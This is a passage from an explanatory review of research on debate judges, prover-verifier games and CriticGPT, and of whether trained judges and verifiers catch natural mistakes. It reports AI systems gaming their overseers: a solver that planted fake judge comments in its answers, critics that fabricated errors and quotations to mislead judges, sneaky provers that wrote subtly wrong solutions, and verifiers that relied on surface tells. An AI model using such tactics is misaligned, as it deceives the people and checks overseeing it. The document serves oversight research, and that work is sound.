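He had also hoped that judge accuracy would rise as the debaters got stronger, since better debaters should make the truth easier to see. He measured strength by how often a debater won. Some versions had trained for longer, and some wrote several arguments and submitted the one the judge found most convincing. Judge accuracy showed no strong trend, which he attributed to the limits of the models of the time.

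Mismatched debaters had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell sharply when the stronger debater argued for the false answer, but the judge trained for 50 steps held up notably better than its earlier versions. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for transfer, because a judge that resists the better-argued false case has become less swayed by skilled argument alone. However, all these debaters came from the same model, and the judge may just have got used to its style.

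### Removing the debate

A more direct test is to give a debate-trained judge a case with no debate attached. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Beyond Risk Cues* while building a detector for scam videos on YouTube. Their dataset has 6,614 videos, about a third of them scams. The difficult cases are innocent videos with the same warning signs as scams. In one, a speaker offers viewers a chance at a $50 gift card if they like, subscribe and comment. All three models that the researchers compared with their own system on this video classified it as a scam.

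In their system, a prosecutor argues that the video is a scam and a defender argues that it isn't. For the gift card video, the prosecutor quoted the offer and called it a solicitation. The defender replied that the speaker didn't ask for money or personal details. A program checks that each quotation appears in the source, and the judge is warned that an accurate quotation can still support a wrong conclusion. Unlike the QuALITY judges, this judge also has the evidence itself (twelve frames, the title, the description and a transcript of the speech), which it can examine even without the debaters.

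Wang and colleagues had a large model, GPT-5.5, write arguments for both sides of every training video, then trained a much smaller model to debate using those arguments. In use, the judge would see arguments from the small debater, so training it only on GPT-5.5's arguments would have created a mismatch. Letting the small debater argue about the videos it had trained on would have created another, because it might repeat what it had memorised about them. So they split the training videos into two halves, trained one debater on each, and had each debater write debates about the other half, a technique called cross-fitting. For a quarter of the videos, they also gave the judge examples without any debate so that it could practise deciding alone, which takes less computation.

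They did not test the judge without cross-fitting or without the debate-free examples, so their results don't show how much either contributed. They did remove the debate, first at test time and then from training as well. The results below are for Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters. False alarms are cases where the judge called an innocent video with warning signs a scam.

| Judge | Accuracy | False alarms |
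|---|---|---|
| Trained on debates, tested with a debate | 93.4% | 4.4% |
| Trained on debates, tested without one | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained on the same videos without debates | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Untrained | 82.3% | 34.8% |

The two middle rows are close to the comparison needed to test the claim about ordinary questions. Two copies of one model learned from the same videos, one with debates and one without, and each then judged new videos on its own. The debate-trained copy did better, and Wang and colleagues conclude that debate training transfers to the judge's own predictions.

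The difference is tiny, though, since the percentages work out to 89 errors against 96 on 1,324 test videos. Another training run could easily reverse a gap that small. The researchers also made this comparison on only one of their two models.

The published rates imply that false alarms fell from 41 with the ordinary copy to 33 with the debate-trained one, while missed scams stayed almost level, at 55 and no more than 56 respectively. A judge that had only become more lenient would have missed more scams, so this looks like a small improvement in telling scams from non-scams. Restoring the debate at test time lowered false alarms to 24 but raised missed scams to 64, which is mostly the effect of a higher threshold for calling something a scam.

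The two copies also did not get equal training. The debate-trained judge trained on two debates about nearly every video, one by GPT-5.5 and one by the small debater, and on a quarter of the videos once more without a debate. The ordinary copy trained on each video once per pass. The debates also gave the judge a much larger model's interpretation of each video, and honest notes from GPT-5.5 might have helped as much as arguments for both sides. Training on some videos without debates also gave the judge practice in the test format, so the result doesn't show that a judge trained only on debates would do well without them.

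The improvement came on the innocent videos, which nobody made to deceive anyone, so in that respect the test is closer to everyday use than it first appears. The scam videos are less like ordinary input because their makers do want to deceive someone, even if not this judge.

Debate training had a much larger effect on resistance to persuasion. Wang and colleagues took the videos that each judge had classified correctly, added one misleading argument, and counted how often the verdict flipped. The untrained Qwen judge flipped 8.5 percent of the time. Ordinary training made it far more accurate but raised the flip rate to 12.9 percent, while debate training brought the rate down to 2.2 percent. On the second model, GLM-4.1V, the rate was 57.6 percent without training, 12.2 after ordinary training and 4.4 after debate training, so ordinary training doesn't always make a judge easier to mislead.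 GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments for both training and testing, so the judges weren't tested on arguments from an unfamiliar model.

Debate training helped the judge a lot against misleading arguments, but its gain on plain inputs is doubtful. The other debate experiments discussed here, from Anthropic, NYU, Google DeepMind and Palaestra Research, did not test a debate-trained judge on answers without a debate, so most of the direct evidence on the question is a difference of seven videos.

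### A judge trained once and then frozen

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a 2024 NYU experiment that used a trained judge. The judge's training ended before the experiment's own debates began, so the experiment is not evidence that a judge learns from debates. Samuel Arnesen and his co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier studies, in which people or GPT-4 models had done the arguing. They trained it to match the verdicts and stated confidence of the human judges in those studies, including the roughly one in ten verdicts that were wrong.

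They trained the judge because the untrained model gave overconfident probabilities, which make a poor reward, and because it agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant had the right answer only half the time. After fine-tuning, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts of both kinds. Like Anthropic's result, this is transfer to new material of the same kind as the training data.

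The judge then stayed fixed while a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, trained to win debates before it. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points on 433 questions (p < 10⁻⁶). Since the judge never trained on these debates, the improvement came from the debaters. By the end of training, they quoted almost twice as many words from the story, which gave the judge more of the text to judge from.

Two other findings are more relevant to how a trained judge might behave in ordinary use. The first is about its threshold for accepting an answer. When the Llama model first acted as a consultant, the judge accepted its answer only 36 percent of the time, even though half the answers were right. As the consultant trained, the rate rose to about 50 percent. The researchers suspected that the early consultant was either less skilled than the speakers in the judge's training data or unfamiliar to the judge. In either case,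 a judge that had learned to accept about the right share of answers from one group of speakers was too strict with a new one, and an office assistant would also be new to it.

The other concerns what the judge gets out of a debate. The NYU team compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate | 77% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, side by side | 75% |
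| The same two consultants in separate sessions, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| One consultant | 68% |

The judge did almost as well with the two consultants, who never saw each other's arguments, as with a debate. In another test, single-turn debates, which allowed no replies, gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. Rebuttal barely seemed to matter, and most of the benefit came from having a case for each answer and comparing the cases directly.

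That is discouraging for transfer to ordinary questions, where the judge gets only one case. Nearly half of this judge's training transcripts were consultancies, which have a single speaker, yet it was still nine points worse in that format. If debate practice mainly improves the comparison of two cases, it will help little when there is only one. The QuALITY setup exaggerates the problem, because the judge can't open the story and look for the other side, whereas the manager with the cleaning contract could look for it.

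### How debate protects a judge that never learns

In a Google DeepMind experiment, debate kept a judge's verdicts sound even though the judge was not trained during the experiment. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, to judge a stronger model that was learning to solve competition mathematics. The stronger model wrote solutions as the solver and attacked them as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the judge's accuracy, not for training.

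The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Unlike plain accuracy, the measure doesn't reward a judge for accepting every answer when most answers are right.

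Without a critic, this score fell steadily. The solver learned to put fake comments from the judge or the critic in its solutions, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did this in about 90 percent of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the score stayed stable for much longer.

The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without a critic. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. It probably matters more that the gain lasted than how large it was, because accuracy without a critic declined after its peak, and a developer who has no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

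Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's length to get these results. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more, won on almost every problem, and, according to their own summary, accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle point. The researchers think a critic will learn to exploit current judges unless something restricts it.

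All of this protects the solver's training. Once training ends, the developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so they don't need the judge to have improved. The judge's weights never changed, so any good judgment the system showed depended on the critic, and the judge is as easy to fool as before when it sees a single solution without the critic.

One of their side experiments supports training the judge. Using the true answers, they trained the critic model to say whether solutions in a fixed set were right, and it learned to do this accurately. They then trained it to persuade the fixed judge of the right verdict, and progress was slow. The model could tell which solutions were right but had trouble convincing a stubborn or inconsistent judge. A judge that could learn might have removed this obstacle. However, Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better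 than continually updating the judge, because debate lets the judge draw on the stronger model's abilities.

### Better answers from a worse judge

A fixed judge's verdicts can become steadily less accurate during debate training while the answers improve. This happened in a study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own. Both studies used competition mathematics, a critic and a weaker judge, but in the Wells study the critic learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emphatic terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree that the solution looked right, then condemn it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became less accurate, but more slowly.

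A solver can still learn from such a judge because a judge whose threshold is far too strict can still discriminate between right and wrong solutions. Training of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the judge accepts only 20 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. Right solutions still score better than wrong ones, so the solver learns to produce them. The strictness lowers every score, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. But an office manager who used this judge to screen advice would see it reject four out of five correct answers.

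It is unclear how far the result generalizes. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver in this study could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited the length of its reasoning, apparently to leave room for improvement. The published curves also come from a single run of each version. But Google DeepMind found the same combination in runs with a deliberately weakened judge. When the researchers instructed the critic to mislead that judge, it fabricated errors and the judge accepted them, yet the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with a normal critic. Better answers after debate training are therefore poor evidence about the judge, and no evidence that it could work alone.

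### What such critiques would teach a judge

If a developer now trained the judge on these debates, using the true answers, the judge would probably first learn to discount the critic's conclusions. If the critic rejects 95 percent of right solutions and 99 percent of wrong ones, and a quarter of all solutions are wrong, a rejection raises the chance that a solution is wrong only from 25 percent to about 26. Learning to discount these rejections would correct the judge's excessive strictness, but it wouldn't help with ordinary answers, which come without a critic.

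The judge might also learn something harmful. In the Google DeepMind runs, the critic used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. With the weakened judge, it also invented quotations. If a critic is most emphatic when it has found no real mistake, the judge can learn to treat emphasis as a sign that the solution is correct. The judge could then draw the wrong conclusion when an assistant puts its most important warning in bold.

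The labels in these mathematics debates cause a further problem because they depend only on the final answer. A critic may correctly object that the solver skipped a step, but if the final answer is right, the label still counts against the critic. Over many debates, the judge would learn to overlook gaps in reasoning. That might be acceptable where an answer is simply right or wrong, but it would be a bad habit in a judge of contract advice, where the reasoning is often the only part the manager can check.

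Kenton and colleagues mention a related difficulty. Once the judge spots a flaw in a solution, it can't rely on the solver's answer, and has to work out the correct answer to know whether the solver reached it despite the flaw. Training would therefore reward the judge for solving the problem itself. This skill should carry over very well to single answers, since it needs no debate. But the judge would have improved more at mathematics than at judging, and ordinary practice on mathematics problems might have taught it the same skill more efficiently.

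The most useful habit a judge could learn from these debates is checking the step that the critic disputes. After doing this thousands of times, a judge may learn which steps tend to fail and check them without prompting. Researchers have measured whether judges check the disputed step, but only in untrained judges.

### Checking a critique or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues read their judges' written verdicts and recorded whether each judge had worked through the answer itself or only summarised what others had said. For example, when a critic says a program fails on a certain input, a judge of the first kind traces what the program does with that input, while a judge of the second kind rejects the program after stating only that the critic has found a failing case.

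The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, either alone or with the critic's opening statement.

| Stronger model and judge | Answer alone | With critic | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | Yes |
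| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% | No |

In the first three pairings, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have approved. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the last two pairings, debate made no difference.

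Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats what the critic says as a claim to verify. Both conditions held in three of their pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show which matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The researchers tested only five pairings, all on code and logic puzzles, and they call the pattern a hypothesis. These rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often a judge checked an answer and still got it wrong.

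Even the judges that checked the critic's objections depended heavily on the critic. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score. The judge did some verification but relied on the critic to spot mistakes, and it would presumably lose that advantage without the critic, because checking an objection is a different skill from finding one.

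Training could teach a judge either to check answers itself or to repeat the critic, depending on how good the critic is. Suppose the judge is right 75 percent of the time when it checks answers itself, and the critic is right 85 percent of the time. The judge would then score higher by repeating the critic. Training that rewards only correct verdicts would favour repetition, unless the judge could beat 85 percent by combining the critic's findings with its own. A judge that learned to repeat the critic would do very well in debates but would have had little practice at working alone.

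Now suppose that the critic objects to every answer, as in the study by Wells and colleagues, and that half the answers are wrong. A judge that repeats the critic is right 50 percent of the time, while one that checks is still right 75 percent of the time, so training would favour checking. An unreliable critic, though unhelpful to a fixed judge, could therefore be better than a well-informed one for training a judge that will later work alone. This is only a prediction, because Elasky and colleagues trained no judges and Wells and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

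The results for the two weaker judges in the table give some reason to think that such training could work. When they saw only the answer, both checked most of the answers they judged correctly, but they stopped checking when a critic gave an opinion. They already had the habit of checking that ordinary questions require. Debate training would need to preserve that habit when a critic is present, but if the critic is usually right, training might eliminate it instead.

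## Do verifiers and critics trained on deliberately wrong answers catch natural mistakes?

A verifier checks single solutions in both training and everyday use, whereas a judge of debates no longer hears an opposing debater once training ends. The main change for a verifier is that a model or a paid contractor made the training errors on purpose, while errors in everyday use are accidental, like the assistant's failure to read the schedule to the cleaning contract.

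### A game with a helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained verifiers at OpenAI on grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. In the game, a large model, the prover, writes a worked solution, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores it. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. Both kinds of prover should get the verifier to accept their solutions, but the sneaky prover's solutions should be wrong. Its instructions ask for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid.

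Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers gather solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They train a fresh copy of the verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. They freeze that verifier and train a fresh copy of the prover against it, in both roles.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the pool and start the next round.

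The prover and verifier start again from the same weights every round, and the verifier always gets the same amount of training, so only the mix of solutions changes. The two models also train on separate halves of the problems.

Let V(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem and maximises the average of

ln σ[V(x, z_right) − V(x, z_wrong)]

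where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−t), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The value rises as the right solution pulls ahead of the wrong one. A small penalty on large scores keeps them centred on zero.

The prover makes several attempts at each problem in each role. Let V′ be the score of one attempt minus the average score of the batch. The reward depends on the role, on whether the final answer is right, and on whether the attempt scored above average:

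| | Right answer, above-average score | Wrong answer, above-average score | Any other attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | V′ | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky prover | −V′ | V′ | −1 |

Suppose the helpful prover makes three attempts that score 4, 1 and 1. The average is 2, so the top attempt earns 2 if its answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. The other attempts lose 1 each, even if their answers are right. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to make the prover put convincing the verifier ahead of playing its role, which made training work better in practice.

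The wrong solutions that scored well became harder to spot as the rounds went on. One from round 0 converts three hours into 150 minutes, then subtracts 110 from 150 and gets 33. In one from round 3, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution adds up the rooms correctly and explains sensibly why they must round up to whole gallons, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, a slip a tired person could easily make. The flatmates therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

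In theory, a verifier that plays this game perfectly would also catch every natural mistake. Kirchner and colleagues call a verifier sound if it rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Those solutions include honest mistakes. They prove that, in an idealised version where provers can write anything, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is sound and the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Real training only approximates this. A sneaky prover earns little reward for errors that the verifier already catches, and there are others it never discovers, so it may never write whole families of ordinary mistakes.

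### Learning the prover's tell

A verifier can also do well in the game without checking anything. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, point out that it may learn to rely on the prover's "tell", a feature of the messages that happens to correlate with the right answer.

In one of their toy tasks, the prover sees a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and sends the verifier one symbol. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer 1, whatever the bit is. It can send "1" only when the bit is 1 and "0" only when the bit is 0, but it can send any other symbol at any time, so only "1" proves that the bit is 1. Suppose that, during training, the prover happens to send "7" whenever the bit is 1 and "9" whenever it is 0. A verifier that answers 1 on seeing "7" will then be right every time, but the prover could also send "7" when the bit is 0.

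High accuracy during training doesn't show whether a verifier can still be fooled, so Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and then either kept training the prover or searched directly for the messages most likely to convince the verifier. For comparison, they trained a second verifier with a cooperative prover whose goal was always the correct verdict. When they turned the prover against it, the second verifier accepted every false claim, while the first rejected them all. In another task, the prover told the verifier where to look for a coloured plus sign in a small image. The results were almost the same, with a few errors when the researchers optimised the messages directly.

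Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover in their game had written a solution. At the end of the first round it could separate them almost perfectly, presumably by surface features, since it was too small to check much arithmetic. In the last round it did little better than chance. With a different reward, which gave a fixed low value to any solution that didn't fit the prover's role, the two provers remained easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifier did not become steadily more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier was learning to recognise which prover had written each solution.

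For everyday use, this check matters at least as much as attacking a frozen verifier. A verifier that has learned to recognise a sneaky prover's style may accept an assistant's honest mistake because it lacks that style. Attacks on a frozen verifier expose this weakness only if the prover learns to hide its style. A small classifier can detect the weakness with less compute, before the verifier's training ends.

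### Stronger against attack, untested against ordinary errors

The verifiers did become harder to mislead. In most of their experiments, Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, both from the GPT-4 family. With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. To check that this was not a side effect of one model playing both the helpful and sneaky provers, they trained new provers to attack the frozen verifiers, using three different rewards. These attackers also needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. From round 1 on, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three attacks for the full 8,000 training steps. Two of the three attacks beat the smaller verifier until round 4.

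The verifier's size relative to the prover mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the provers wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either problem.

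One of the attacks is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, like a policy trained against a fixed judge. Later verifiers resisted this attack for longer, so training on deliberately wrong solutions did help with errors that arise from ordinary optimisation. Training verifiers on the outputs of provers rewarded only for the score, by contrast, improved resistance to deliberate attacks only in some cases. Both findings come from a single type of problem and closely related models.

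The evidence on natural mistakes comes from the helpful prover. It was trained to produce correct solutions, so its wrong ones are the closest the experiment has to natural errors. The researchers took sets of its solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and checked whether the verifier gave its top score to a right one. The verifier did so more often in later rounds. But each round's verifier scored only solutions from that round's prover, and helpful provers wrote clearer solutions as training went on, which made them easier to score. Part or all of the improvement could therefore come from changes in the prover rather than in the verifier.

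The experiment already contained the two verifiers needed to test the claim about ordinary questions. The round 0 verifier had trained only on solutions from the original prover, which nobody had asked to deceive. Later verifiers started from the same weights and had the same amount of training, but part of their data came from sneaky provers. Running both on the same set of ordinary solutions would have shown whether the sneaky provers' solutions helped. A set from a different model or a different kind of problem would have been a harder test, but Kirchner and colleagues did not study transfer beyond their dataset.

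### People with 45 seconds to judge

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds for each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator, and received no feedback on their verdicts. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had nearly 16,000 judgments.

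The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original prover, and far more of them were correct. When a prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them.

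Results on sneaky solutions come from a separate pilot in which ten people had a minute for each solution. They identified a fairly high share correctly at first but did worse on solutions from later rounds. The researchers warn that this pilot may be flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline, and practice could have hidden some of it.

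The studies show that solutions written to satisfy a small verifier can also be easier for people to check. They don't show that adversarial practice improves a human judge, because none of these people trained on wrong solutions. The manager with the cleaning contract would benefit if the assistant learned to quote the minimum term beside the notice period, but would be no better at judging an assistant that had never been trained to satisfy a verifier.

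### Bugs that contractors planted

The most direct comparison between planted and natural errors comes from a study of a critic rather than a verifier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer it flags, and explains what is wrong with them.

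For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as though they had caught it in code review. They could test each bug on an existing critic, and the researchers asked them to make sure the critic missed it in at least one of three tries. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The researchers twice replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one, so the later bugs were meant to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

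The contractor who had inserted a bug then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to score highly with it. To produce a final critique, a search procedure generated 28 candidates and picked the one with the highest total of predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

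Planted code could also contain tells, such as traces of a hasty edit. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models struggled, which suggests there was no trivial giveaway, though larger ones improved steadily. Giving a verdict and finding a bug also proved to be partly separate skills. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. A critic's success on natural errors is therefore weak evidence that a verifier with the same training would do equally well.

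Errors chosen to get past one model may not resemble errors that are hard in general. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, used a language model to plant bugs in the lines of code to which a bug detector gave the least attention weight. The detectors' miss rate was up to 40.5 percent higher for these than for other planted bugs. But in one example, the altered function sets its result to null, the value for "nothing", and then returns null, which a programmer would probably notice quickly. A detector trained on such bugs might learn to catch them without getting much better at catching the mistakes programmers really make. Ibrahimzada and colleagues built the bugs for testing and didn't train a detector on them.

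### The same critic on real bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs came from ordinary rating work, where someone had given an answer a low score and described a clear problem. In both tests, contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs |
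|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | A contractor editing ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT |
| How hard people found it | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| How often contractors preferred the model's critique to a person's | More than 80% | 63% |

The critic's advantage over people shrank on natural bugs but did not disappear. The smaller advantage doesn't necessarily mean that the critic did worse, because the human reviewers had an easier task. A person had already found each of the natural bugs once, which also favours the humans. The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per review.

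Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs to ordinary ChatGPT's in 63 percent of comparisons, but that figure includes the search for better and longer critiques. Without the search, CriticGPT's reviews of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's, even though it missed far fewer planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This narrowing, observed in a model trained on real data, is the same kind that practice against an opponent could cause in a judge.

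ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, however, so it was not a fair baseline. The researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on a smaller share of its usual data, with a schedule close to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT found more natural bugs than this version and raised fewer false alarms. So training mostly on planted bugs produced a better critic of natural bugs than ordinary assistant training did, but it also made the critic more likely to miss some kinds of natural error.

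### Why the planted bugs helped

Another OpenAI experiment comes closer to comparing a judge trained on adversarial data with an identical copy trained on ordinary data. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on critiques of unaltered ChatGPT code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs than critics whose training included tampered code. GPT-4, rather than people, graded this test.

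The researchers suspect that planting bugs helped because it made critiques easier to compare, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears that deliberately wrong answers teach a critic to catch ordinary mistakes. When contractors compared two critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, because nobody knew for certain what was wrong with the code. With a planted bug, they had a written description of the error and could check which critique mentioned it. They agreed more often, which gave the reward model better data to learn from.

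If that explanation is right, the gain came from knowing where the error was rather than from the intent to deceive. Natural bugs with equally careful descriptions might have worked as well, or better, since they would also have had the right mix of error types. But they would have taken a lot of work to collect, and planting errors is at least an easy way to get good labels.

McAleese and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Doing so would require giving three critics the same amount of training, one on planted bugs that an earlier critic had missed, one on planted bugs chosen without a critic, and one on well-described natural bugs. Comparing the first two would show what the adversarial selection adds. Comparing them with the third would show whether planting bugs helps when the labels are equally good.

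### Errors in answers already rated flawless

People had already caught every natural bug in the main test, but supervision most needs help with the errors that people miss. McAleese and colleagues looked for such errors in ChatGPT's training data, among answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code, so the critic was also working outside the subject it had trained on. They ran CriticGPT on many of the answers, without the search procedure. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique.

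In 24 percent of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The critic found hundreds of errors that the original raters had overlooked.

The two percentages measure the critic's skill only indirectly. The 24 percent applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6 percent applies to all answers rated flawless. Reading a critique may also have changed what the second contractor counted as a serious problem. Because ordinary ChatGPT did not review the same answers, it is unclear how much of the critic's success came from training on planted bugs rather than from GPT-4's general knowledge. The result does show that the critic could still find real errors on unfamiliar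 subjects after this training.

The critic was less successful on hard programming problems. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two of ChatGPT's solutions to a competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly, even though these were natural errors that people struggled to find, the kind a developer would want a critic to catch. McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution, while the critic reviewed each solution only once.

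### Invented problems

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its critiques contained many more invented problems and trivial complaints than people's critiques did, though substantially fewer than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still "quite high". In one example, CriticGPT made two specific objections to a short program a person had written to encrypt and decrypt text. It concluded that the issues needed fixing, but at least one of them didn't exist.

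Models that invented more bugs also found more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Changing the length bonus in CriticGPT's search procedure traded real bugs found against bugs invented, much as changing a judge's threshold trades errors caught against false alarms. That trade-off can't explain why CriticGPT beat the smaller version of ChatGPT, because CriticGPT found more real bugs and also invented fewer.

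Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft review often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their finished reviews covered about as much as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviews people wrote unaided. When a verifier works without supervision, nobody removes its false alarms. These will be more common if most of its training answers contained an error, as CriticGPT's did, and errors are rarer in the answers it checks.

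### Separating the solution from its explanation

A prover that must satisfy a small verifier solves fewer problems than one trained only to be right, a loss known as the legibility tax. In Kirchner's experiments, the prover solved about 60 percent of problems when it had to satisfy the verifier and about 80 percent when trained only to be right, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. To reduce this loss, they split the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer and then keep it fixed. A translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check.

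The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky one must argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer so that it can avoid it. A faithful translation with an above-average score earns a reward if the solver's answer was right and a penalty if that answer was wrong. The verifier learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, whichever translator presented them.

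The verifier's training data include natural mistakes as well as deliberate ones, which is valuable for ordinary use. Kim and Lee's solver was right on 57.0 percent of new problems, so many of the faithful translations must have contained unintended wrong answers. A developer could measure the verifier's accuracy on each kind of mistake separately and see whether training on one improved its accuracy on the other.

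Kim and Lee's main results concern the translator, which kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the combined system was right on 56.9 percent of new problems, against 22.3 percent for their version of the original game. They acknowledge that part of this difference may arise because the prover in the original game had no room to reason before writing its proof. They trained models that are small by current standards (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion) and ran two rounds. Their evidence about the verifier is that the sneaky translator needed more steps to beat it in the second round. They report no test on solutions from outside the game and no study with people.

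### A judge that learns from past outputs

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without deliberately wrong answers. In its method, reinforced adversarial learning, the judge learns to distinguish reference answers from those of a second model, the generator. The generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference. Both models train together, and the judge gets no labels showing whether the generated answers are right.

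The reward was nevertheless good enough to train the generator to multiply. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the generator multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 94.9 percent of the time, about as often as when an exact checker supplied the reward (93.8 percent). The judge's accuracy at telling reference answers from generated ones fell towards 50 percent, because no judge can distinguish a correct product in the reference set from the same product written by the generator. Its scores still tended to be lower for answers that were further from the correct product.

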